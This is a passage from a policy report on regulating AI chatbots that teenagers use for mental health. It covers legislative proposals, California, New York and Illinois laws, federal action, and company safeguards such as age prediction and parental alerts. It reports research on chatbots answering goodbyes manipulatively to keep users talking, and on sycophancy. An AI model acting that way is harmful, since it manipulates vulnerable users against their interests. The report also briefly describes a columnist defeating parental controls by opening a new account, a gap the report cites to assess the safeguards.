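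McBain wants a person to review the most serious cases. Suppose 10 million teenagers use a chatbot each week and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning, the rate OpenAI estimated for all its users. If software catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, reviewers would see about 12,000 teenagers in danger and 10,000 who were not each week. At ten minutes per case, this would take about 90 full-time reviewers. A large company could afford that, but strangers would be reading the private conversations of the teenagers flagged by mistake.

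### Alerts to parents

With the same error rates, about 45% of alerts to parents would be false. A student who writes a short story about suicide can ignore a crisis number on her screen, but she can't ignore a frightened parent. The SAFE KIDS Act would require prompt notification when a minor is at risk of imminent harm. Reason describes an earlier bill that would have required that parents be told immediately about any suicidal thoughts their child expressed.

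The best argument for alerts is that parents often don't know their child is suicidal. The RAND survey's 63.3% figure suggests that many parents won't learn of these conversations from their children, but also that many teenagers value the privacy that alerts would take away. Ambrose worries about children whose parents "do not have their best interests in mind", though that comment was about a different proposal, which would have companies keep logs of children's conversations.

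A law could reduce these risks by requiring a trained person to check each alert and letting teenagers name another adult in advance. Neither measure would reassure everyone, and it is still unknown how many teenagers would stop confiding.

### Limits on engagement features

The Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026) criticizes rewards, nudges and notifications that keep children talking. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026), a proposal to treat companion chatbots as a public health problem, also criticizes human-like design and sycophancy. The Congressional Research Service describes research in which chatbots responded manipulatively when users said goodbye, and those users stayed longer than users who got a plain farewell. That research doesn't show whether the extra time harms people.

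Ambrose objects that "addiction" is not a medically accurate term for chatbot use and that "sycophancy" is too vague to ban, because users may disagree about what is polite and what is flattery. Ambrose also points out that people prefer sycophantic chatbots even when the advice is bad. That is at least as good an argument for regulation as against it, because it suggests that competition for users won't solve the problem. Ambrose's figure that only 9% of answers from Anthropic's chatbot are sycophantic is misleading, because the rate was much higher in conversations about relationships.

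The objection about vagueness is harder to answer, because an inspector can easily check whether an app rewards daily logins but not whether a reply is "excessively" agreeable. Laws that name specific features are therefore more practical than a general ban on flattery. Ambrose would leave most of these features to parental controls, which do little if parents don't know about the app.

Time limits would probably do little about mental health advice in particular, since few users in the RAND survey asked for it daily. McBain also doubts that reminders to take breaks achieve much.

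### A ban on posing as a therapist

Whyte wants to ban chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed clinicians. Liao and colleagues' results for a therapist character show that a professional title can give false reassurance. A false claim to hold a license is also easy to define, and American speech law gives misleading commercial claims little protection.

Hawley's bill would go further and require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not licensed therapists, according to Biometric Update's *AI chatbots face age assurance clampdown prompted by teen suicide, psychosis*. The Congressional Research Service warns that people may stop noticing such reminders and that constant warnings could pose risks for vulnerable users. Banning chatbots from falsely claiming to be licensed therapists avoids both problems.

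Whyte would also stop chatbots from suggesting conditions such as anxiety or depression. This would prevent errors like the diagnosis that a simulated 16-year-old persuaded a chatbot to give in Mock and colleagues' tests. But it would also stop a chatbot from telling a boy who has felt hopeless for a month that he may be depressed and should see a doctor. Many teenagers with untreated depression don't feel they need treatment, so that suggestion could matter. A rule could ban firm diagnoses and still let a chatbot say what the symptoms might mean.

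*Proposal Aims to Prevent Children From Using AI As a Therapist* (Arcand, 2026) reports on a broader idea. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old, told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. Lawmakers would have to decide whether a teenager who does this is using AI as a therapist.

### Independent testing before release

The SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to assess a chatbot's risks before offering it to children, then pay for an independent audit every year and publish a summary. McBain proposes that a scientific body choose the benchmarks and governments set the targets. Mock and colleagues' results show that tests can reveal large differences between products.

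Ambrose prefers standards that the industry develops itself. Common Sense Media argues in *Protecting Kids in the AI Era* that only guardrails written into law will change the whole industry. Yu's remark about unproven promises supports Common Sense Media's view, at least until outsiders can check what companies say about their products.

The hardest part of auditing a chatbot is deciding what counts as a pass, because the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed so much. Auditors could keep their scenarios secret, as Vowels and colleagues do, and fail a chatbot only for replies that almost any clinician would condemn, such as encouraging a suicide plan. They would need to repeat the test after every major update, because a chatbot that passes in January may run on a different model by March. Passing the test would not show that teenagers who use the chatbot fare better.

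### Medical device review

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews products intended to diagnose or treat illness. As of November 2026, it had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* briefing from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's investigative office. Two companies have advertised that the FDA granted their products a designation for faster review, which does not guarantee authorization.

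McBain would require clinical trials only for products marketed for mental health. The Therabot trial shows that such trials are feasible. But the rule would probably not cover most of the chatbot use that the RAND survey measured, since none of the chatbots named as examples in the survey was a therapy chatbot. The rule could also lead teenagers to use less tested products if it made therapy chatbots scarce or expensive.

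Whyte would require review of any tool that offers diagnosis or treatment, however the company markets it. That rule could cover ChatGPT, and OpenAI might respond by having it refuse to discuss mental health at all. Lawmakers could avoid both outcomes by requiring trials for products that promise treatment and requiring safety audits for the rest.

Ambrose favors Utah's approach, which has licensed therapists help develop mental health chatbots. This is quicker than a trial, but it relies on the therapists' judgment rather than on patient outcomes.

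### Data access for researchers

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows why outside researchers want company records. One developer found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of a week's messages, while Common Sense Media reported that 72% of teenagers had used AI companions. Both figures could be right, because they measure different things. With access to several companies' records, researchers could apply one definition to all of them.

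Whyte wants companies to report serious incidents, much as drug makers report side effects. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider funding studies that last more than a year.

The main objection is privacy. Whyte's own proposals conflict on this point, because he wants strict limits on how long companies keep conversations, but researchers can't study deleted conversations. As a compromise, companies could publish counts by age group under shared definitions and let independent auditors check a sample. The public would then learn how often minors who write about suicide get a dangerous reply, without anyone releasing a transcript. To find out whether those teenagers later needed emergency care, researchers would have to keep some records longer, preferably with the teenagers' consent.

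## Laws and company safeguards in force

Some of these proposals are already law in at least one state. Most of the new state laws apply to "companion chatbots", but a 15-year-old is more likely to confide in ChatGPT or Gemini. Whether a law covers those chatbots depends on its definition of the term, and the definitions vary widely.

| Law | Start date | General-purpose chatbots covered? | Penalty |
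|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Probably | Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| California, Adam's Law | January 1, 2027; most duties July 1, 2027 | Probably | Up to $5,000 per child if negligent, $15,000 if intentional; harmed children can also sue |
| New York, Article 47 | November 5, 2025 | Unclear | Up to $15,000 a day |
| New York, Article 48 | January 1, 2027 | Yes | Up to $25,000 per violation |
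| Illinois, AI therapy law | August 2025 | Probably not, unless offered as therapy | Up to $10,000 per violation |

### California

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations (LegiScan, *Senate Bill No. 243*, 2025). The law exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, but people use ChatGPT for far more than that. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots.

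A company covered by SB 243 must have a protocol to keep its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If a user of any age expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. When the company knows a user is a minor, it must also tell the user that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break every three hours and take steps against sexual content. Companies can avoid these extra duties by not finding out their users' ages.

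From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referral notices their chatbots showed. The totals won't distinguish one teenager who saw a notice ten times from ten who each saw it once, or show whether anyone called.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on the day he signed SB 243. Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) describes the vetoed bill as a ban on offering chatbots to minors unless the company could ensure that the chatbots would not encourage self-harm or hold sexual conversations. On September 10, 2026, Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. The law lets minors keep using chatbots but regulates in detail how the chatbots treat them.

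*SB 1119* requires companies either to determine each user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for children (GovBuddy, 2026). Apps will usually get the age from the phone's operating system, which collects it when someone sets up an account. Eichen and Leong explain that for chatbots used in a web browser, the state's proposed rules would not let companies rely on a user's own statement of age, but would allow methods such as facial analysis. The app check looks weaker, because a child whose phone account has a false birth date will pass as an adult.

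From July 2027, a chatbot that admits minors must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours a day. It must also turn off push notifications and its memory of past conversations. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. The company must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from:

- using excessive flattery
- encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support
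- discouraging a child from taking health or safety concerns to an appropriate adult
- trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless it is a medical device regulated by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA)

The memory rule could make sycophancy and dependence less likely, but it could also make a gradual decline harder for a chatbot to detect. If a boy mentions on Monday that he has stopped eating lunch and on Thursday that he has quit the team, a chatbot without memory will not connect the two. The law lets companies keep information needed for a child's safety, but a company would have to recognize the first remark as a warning sign to keep it on those grounds.

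Under California's chatbot law, a company that determines a threat of self-harm is credible and imminent can either notify a linked parent or connect the child directly to a crisis line. It must notify a parent, if practicable, only once it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, describes a stronger requirement, reporting that companies will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm.

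Companies must have an independent audit by 2029 and every two years after that, but those with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. The exemption will cover many smaller companies that make companion chatbots, the products that did worst in tests with simulated teenagers. It applies only to the audits, so prosecutors can still seek penalties from these companies. Penalties can be calculated per affected child, so a negligent violation affecting 100,000 children could cost a company up to $500 million.

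The two California laws also leave a gap in protections for minors. Adam's Law deletes SB 243's special duties toward known minors, apparently from January 1, 2027, but its own protections don't begin until July 1. During those six months, no companion chatbot law in California will require break reminders for minors, though the duty to refer suicidal users to a crisis service will continue.

### New York

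New York's first AI companion law, Article 47 of its General Business Law, took effect two months before SB 243. Its main rule prohibits offering an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal statements and referring the user to a crisis service (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*). The companion must also tell users, at the start of an interaction and every three hours, that they are not communicating with a human (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025).

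Whether Article 47 covers a product depends on what the product is designed for. Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State* describes the covered products as designed to simulate a human relationship, such as an AI friend or romantic partner. OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as an assistant. A lawyer for the state could reply that ChatGPT remembers personal details and will discuss a user's loneliness for as long as the user wants.

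Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, Article 48, on October 28, 2026, and it makes that argument much harder to make. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which covers any generative AI system that holds a conversation and gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". A customer service or research tool is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can respond on other topics, so the law covers them.

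The law bans 12 categories of unsafe features for minors and for users whose age the company hasn't checked. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), a group that campaigned for the bill, says these include promoting self-harm, simulating human relationships and encouraging children to keep their conversations secret or avoid trusted adults. The ban on encouraging secrecy may have little effect on how many teenagers tell no one about their chatbot use, which the RAND survey measured, since they have plenty of their own reasons not to.

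Companies will have to offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't require government ID, and delete the age data afterward (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The state attorney general can sue for violations. Possible penalties include shutting down the chatbot and destroying data (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

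### Illinois and the other states

Illinois regulates AI therapy rather than AI companions. Since August 2025, its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act has barred anyone from offering therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts the therapy. Professionals can use AI for tasks such as scheduling and, with the patient's consent, for some supporting work, but they can't let it make treatment decisions or communicate with patients as a therapist.

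A company that advertises an AI therapist in Illinois therefore risks a fine, while one that offers a general-purpose chatbot probably doesn't, even if thousands of teenagers ask it about depression. The law defines therapy broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, so the state could try to apply it to ChatGPT. But the law exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, and OpenAI would have a strong argument that ChatGPT is closer to those. The law may remove the products with the best trial results from the Illinois market while leaving the chatbots that most young people use.

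Many more states passed companion chatbot laws in 2026. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) counts twelve states with such laws by the middle of the year, although it names only eleven. All the laws require crisis referrals and reminders that the chatbot isn't human. Georgia's and Washington's crisis rules also cover self-harm related to eating disorders. Arizona's governor vetoed a similar bill.

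Several state laws cover only chatbots that ask emotional or personal questions unprompted, and most exempt systems whose main purpose isn't companionship, so a general-purpose chatbot could easily fall outside them. Colorado's 2026 law is broader. Eichen and Leong say it requires age estimation for any conversational AI service open to the public.

The Washington and Oregon laws both take effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington will require hourly reminders for minors, while Oregon will bar chatbots from simulating romantic interest or emotional dependence with them. MultiState's *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* says that neither law cleanly separates companions from customer service bots. National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot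 Law* (2026) quotes Washington's test, a "sustained human-like relationship with a user", which ChatGPT might or might not meet. Users can sue under both laws, so courts may have to decide whether chatbots like ChatGPT are covered.

### Congress, federal regulators and the courts

Congress has done little to regulate AI, according to Levy, and the main federal proposals on minors are still bills. They include the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors, and the SAFE KIDS Act. On June 29, 2026, the House overwhelmingly approved a package on children's online safety, but PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that differences with Senate versions left its future unclear. A Senate committee then advanced four separate proposals, some on chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation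 Clears Panel* reports that several senators had called the House package "toothless".

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits and make money from engagement. The inquiry extends beyond products sold as companions, since it includes the makers of ChatGPT and Gemini. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Its comparable study of social media and video streaming began in December 2020 and ended with a report in September 2024. On the same schedule, the chatbot report would appear in mid-2029.

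The FTC also enforces the federal law on children's online privacy, which requires companies to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's data. The law protects only children under 13, so it covers only the youngest respondents in the RAND survey.

The FDA decides whether software is a medical device mainly by its intended use, which it judges largely from how the company describes the product. ChatGPT can therefore discuss depression with a teenager without FDA review, while an app marketed as a treatment for depression may need it. The FDA's digital health advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health, but the agency had still authorized none a year later. Adam's Law will bar covered chatbots in California from trying to diagnose or treat a child until a chatbot built for treatment comes under FDA regulation.

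President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal money from some states. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* notes that an executive order doesn't override state law as an act of Congress can. The order also called for a draft federal law that would replace state rules but leave child safety laws in place. That exception doesn't explicitly limit the task force, so it could still sue over a chatbot law.

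NetChoice, which represents technology companies, is asking a federal court to strike down California's law requiring mental health warnings on social media, according to Law360's *NetChoice Seeks To Halt Calif. Social Media Warning Law*. No one appears to have brought a comparable case yet against SB 243, Adam's Law or either New York law, but industry groups may sue before the broadest duties start in 2027.

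Foreign rules also cover some of the chatbots young Americans use. Since March 2026, Australia's online safety codes have required companion chatbots to keep minors away from sexual content and content that encourages self-harm, with fines of up to A$49.5 million. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's age to distort their behavior in a way likely to cause significant harm. Neither directly protects American teenagers, but a company may find it cheaper to build one safer version for everyone.

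### What the companies do

Companies had introduced many of their safeguards before these laws required them, often after lawsuits. The table shows the main age limits:

| Company | Minimum age | Main limits for minors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 13 | Less graphic content, no romantic roleplay, optional parental controls |
| Google (Gemini) | 13, or younger with a parent's approval | Stricter content rules; parents of younger children can switch it off |
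| Meta (Meta AI) | 13 | General assistant available; AI characters suspended for teenagers in January 2026 |
| Character.AI | 18 for open-ended chat | Ended open-ended chat for minors in November 2025 |
| Anthropic (Claude) | 18 | Closes accounts that it finds belong to minors |

Age limits work only if a company knows its users' ages. In January 2026 OpenAI began using software to predict which ChatGPT users are under 18. The software uses signals including the user's stated age, how long the account has existed and the times of day it is active. When the prediction is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the teenage settings, which an adult can remove by submitting a selfie or ID.

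The Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that the system had at one stage mistaken about 12% of minors for adults. If 10 million minors used ChatGPT and that rate still applied, about 1.2 million would get the adult version. A 17-year-old who does homework at midnight and writes like a college student is probably more likely to be misclassified than a 13-year-old.

Meta and Character.AI have limited what their characters can do with teenagers, but a teenager can still ask a general-purpose chatbot to play a friend. Anthropic excludes minors altogether, but it relies partly on users revealing their age to enforce this, so a 15-year-old who never mentions school may go unnoticed.

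### How an alert reaches a parent

OpenAI introduced parental alerts for ChatGPT in September 2025. A message has to pass through several steps before a parent learns of it, and each can fail:

1. **Linking.** A parent and teenager connect their accounts, and both must agree. The teenager can disconnect later, though ChatGPT then tells the parent.
2. **Writing.** She sends a message about suicide or self-harm from the linked account. If she logs out or uses another account, her parent won't get an alert.
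3. **Detection.** Software flags the message as a possible sign of serious danger. It may miss a hint or a euphemism. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its chatbot's safeguards could also become less reliable in long conversations.
4. **Review.** A trained employee reads the flagged exchange and decides whether she appears to be in acute distress. The reviewer may misjudge it or reach it late.
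5. **Notification.** OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The message gives the reason for concern but doesn't include the conversation. The parent may be asleep, or may respond with anger.
6. **Emergency services.** If OpenAI can't reach a parent and believes that a life is in immediate danger, it may contact the authorities. They can't help quickly unless someone knows where she is.

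The share of teenagers in danger whose parents respond to an alert in time is roughly

L × W × D × R × P,

where L is the share with linked accounts and W is the share of those who write from the linked account. D is the chance that the software flags the message, R the chance that a reviewer passes it on, and P the chance that a parent sees it in time and responds well. Suppose W and R are 90% and D and P are 80%. If half of teenagers have linked accounts, the alerts work for about 26% of those in danger. If 2% do, they work for about 1%, and even perfect software, reviewers and parents could raise that only to 2%.

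The 2% figure comes from social media: in January 2024, Snap's chief executive told a Senate committee that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to its parental tool, out of roughly 20 million American teenage users. The share could be higher for ChatGPT, because parents may worry more about chatbots. But most users in the RAND survey had not told their parents, and those who want to keep their chatbot use private have the most reason to refuse to link their accounts.

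Adam's Law may lead more parents and teenagers in California to link their accounts. From July 2027, teenagers there who want to use a chatbot for more than two hours a day, or want it to remember them, will need a linked parent to change the settings. The law also requires companies to promote their parental controls. But its restrictions give teenagers a reason to lie about their age, so its effect will depend partly on how well companies check users' ages.

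### Tests of the safeguards

Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested ChatGPT's parental controls soon after their release. He got around them within minutes by logging out and opening a new account on the same computer. When he used a linked teenage account to discuss suicide and self-harm, the alert took about 24 hours to arrive, which could be far too late for a teenager in immediate danger. His test can't establish how long alerts usually take, and OpenAI has had more than a year to shorten the delay.

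OpenAI's age prediction should make Fowler's workaround less reliable, because the software might identify a teenager from how they use the new account. But a new account has little history to judge from, and a logged-out user has even less.

The tests by Mock and colleagues give more reason to think that age information helps, at least alongside safety instructions. But the two together did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, and both the crisis referral laws and the parental alerts depend on recognizing such signs.

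Nobody has yet shown that any of these laws or safeguards reduces depression, self-harm or suicide. The laws are too new, and companies often change their products nationwide, so researchers have no unaffected state to use for comparison. But if companies impose the time limits in Adam's Law only in California, researchers could compare teenagers there with those in other states before and after July 2027.

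### A 15-year-old in California

Suppose a 15-year-old in California, using an account in her own name with her real birth date, tells ChatGPT in December 2026 that she has felt sad nearly every day for two months. Neither state nor federal law requires ChatGPT to respond in any particular way.

If SB 243 covers ChatGPT, OpenAI must remind her that she is talking to AI and suggest breaks, because it knows she is a minor. But she has not mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the duty to refer her to a crisis service doesn't apply. New York's laws protect users in New York, and Illinois's law probably wouldn't cover ChatGPT even if she lived there. She is too old for the federal children's privacy law, and the FDA has not reviewed ChatGPT as a treatment for depression.

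OpenAI's own safeguards give her the teenage version. It may well suggest that she talk to a parent or doctor, but this depends on how OpenAI trained the model, not on a legal duty. Sadness alone probably wouldn't trigger an alert, even if her mother had linked their accounts. What she writes next could change that:

| What she tells ChatGPT | State law in December 2026 | State law from July 2027 | OpenAI's alert to a linked parent |
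|---|---|---|---|
| She has felt sad for two months | No required reply | Limits on flattery, diagnosis and encouraging reliance; no required referral | Unlikely |
| She has thought about suicide | Crisis referral | Crisis referral | Possible |
| She is in immediate danger | Crisis referral | Crisis referral, plus notice to a linked parent or a direct connection to a crisis line | Likely, if the software detects it |

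The two months of daily sadness in the top row could well be part of a major depressive episode. According to SAMHSA, 15.1% of 12- to 17-year-olds had such an episode in 2025, and about 10.4% had seriously thought about suicide. Even if all of those with suicidal thoughts were also depressed, nearly a third of the depressed teenagers would not have reported any. A law triggered by suicidal statements would not help them unless they mentioned self-harm.

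The July 2027 rules could help her less directly. A chatbot that doesn't flatter her may be more likely to question her belief that nothing will improve, and one that doesn't encourage her to rely on it may be more likely to send her to her mother. But the ban on attempting a diagnosis could work against her. The law doesn't define where information ends and diagnosis begins, and a company worried about penalties of up to $15,000 per child might have its chatbot avoid the word "depression".
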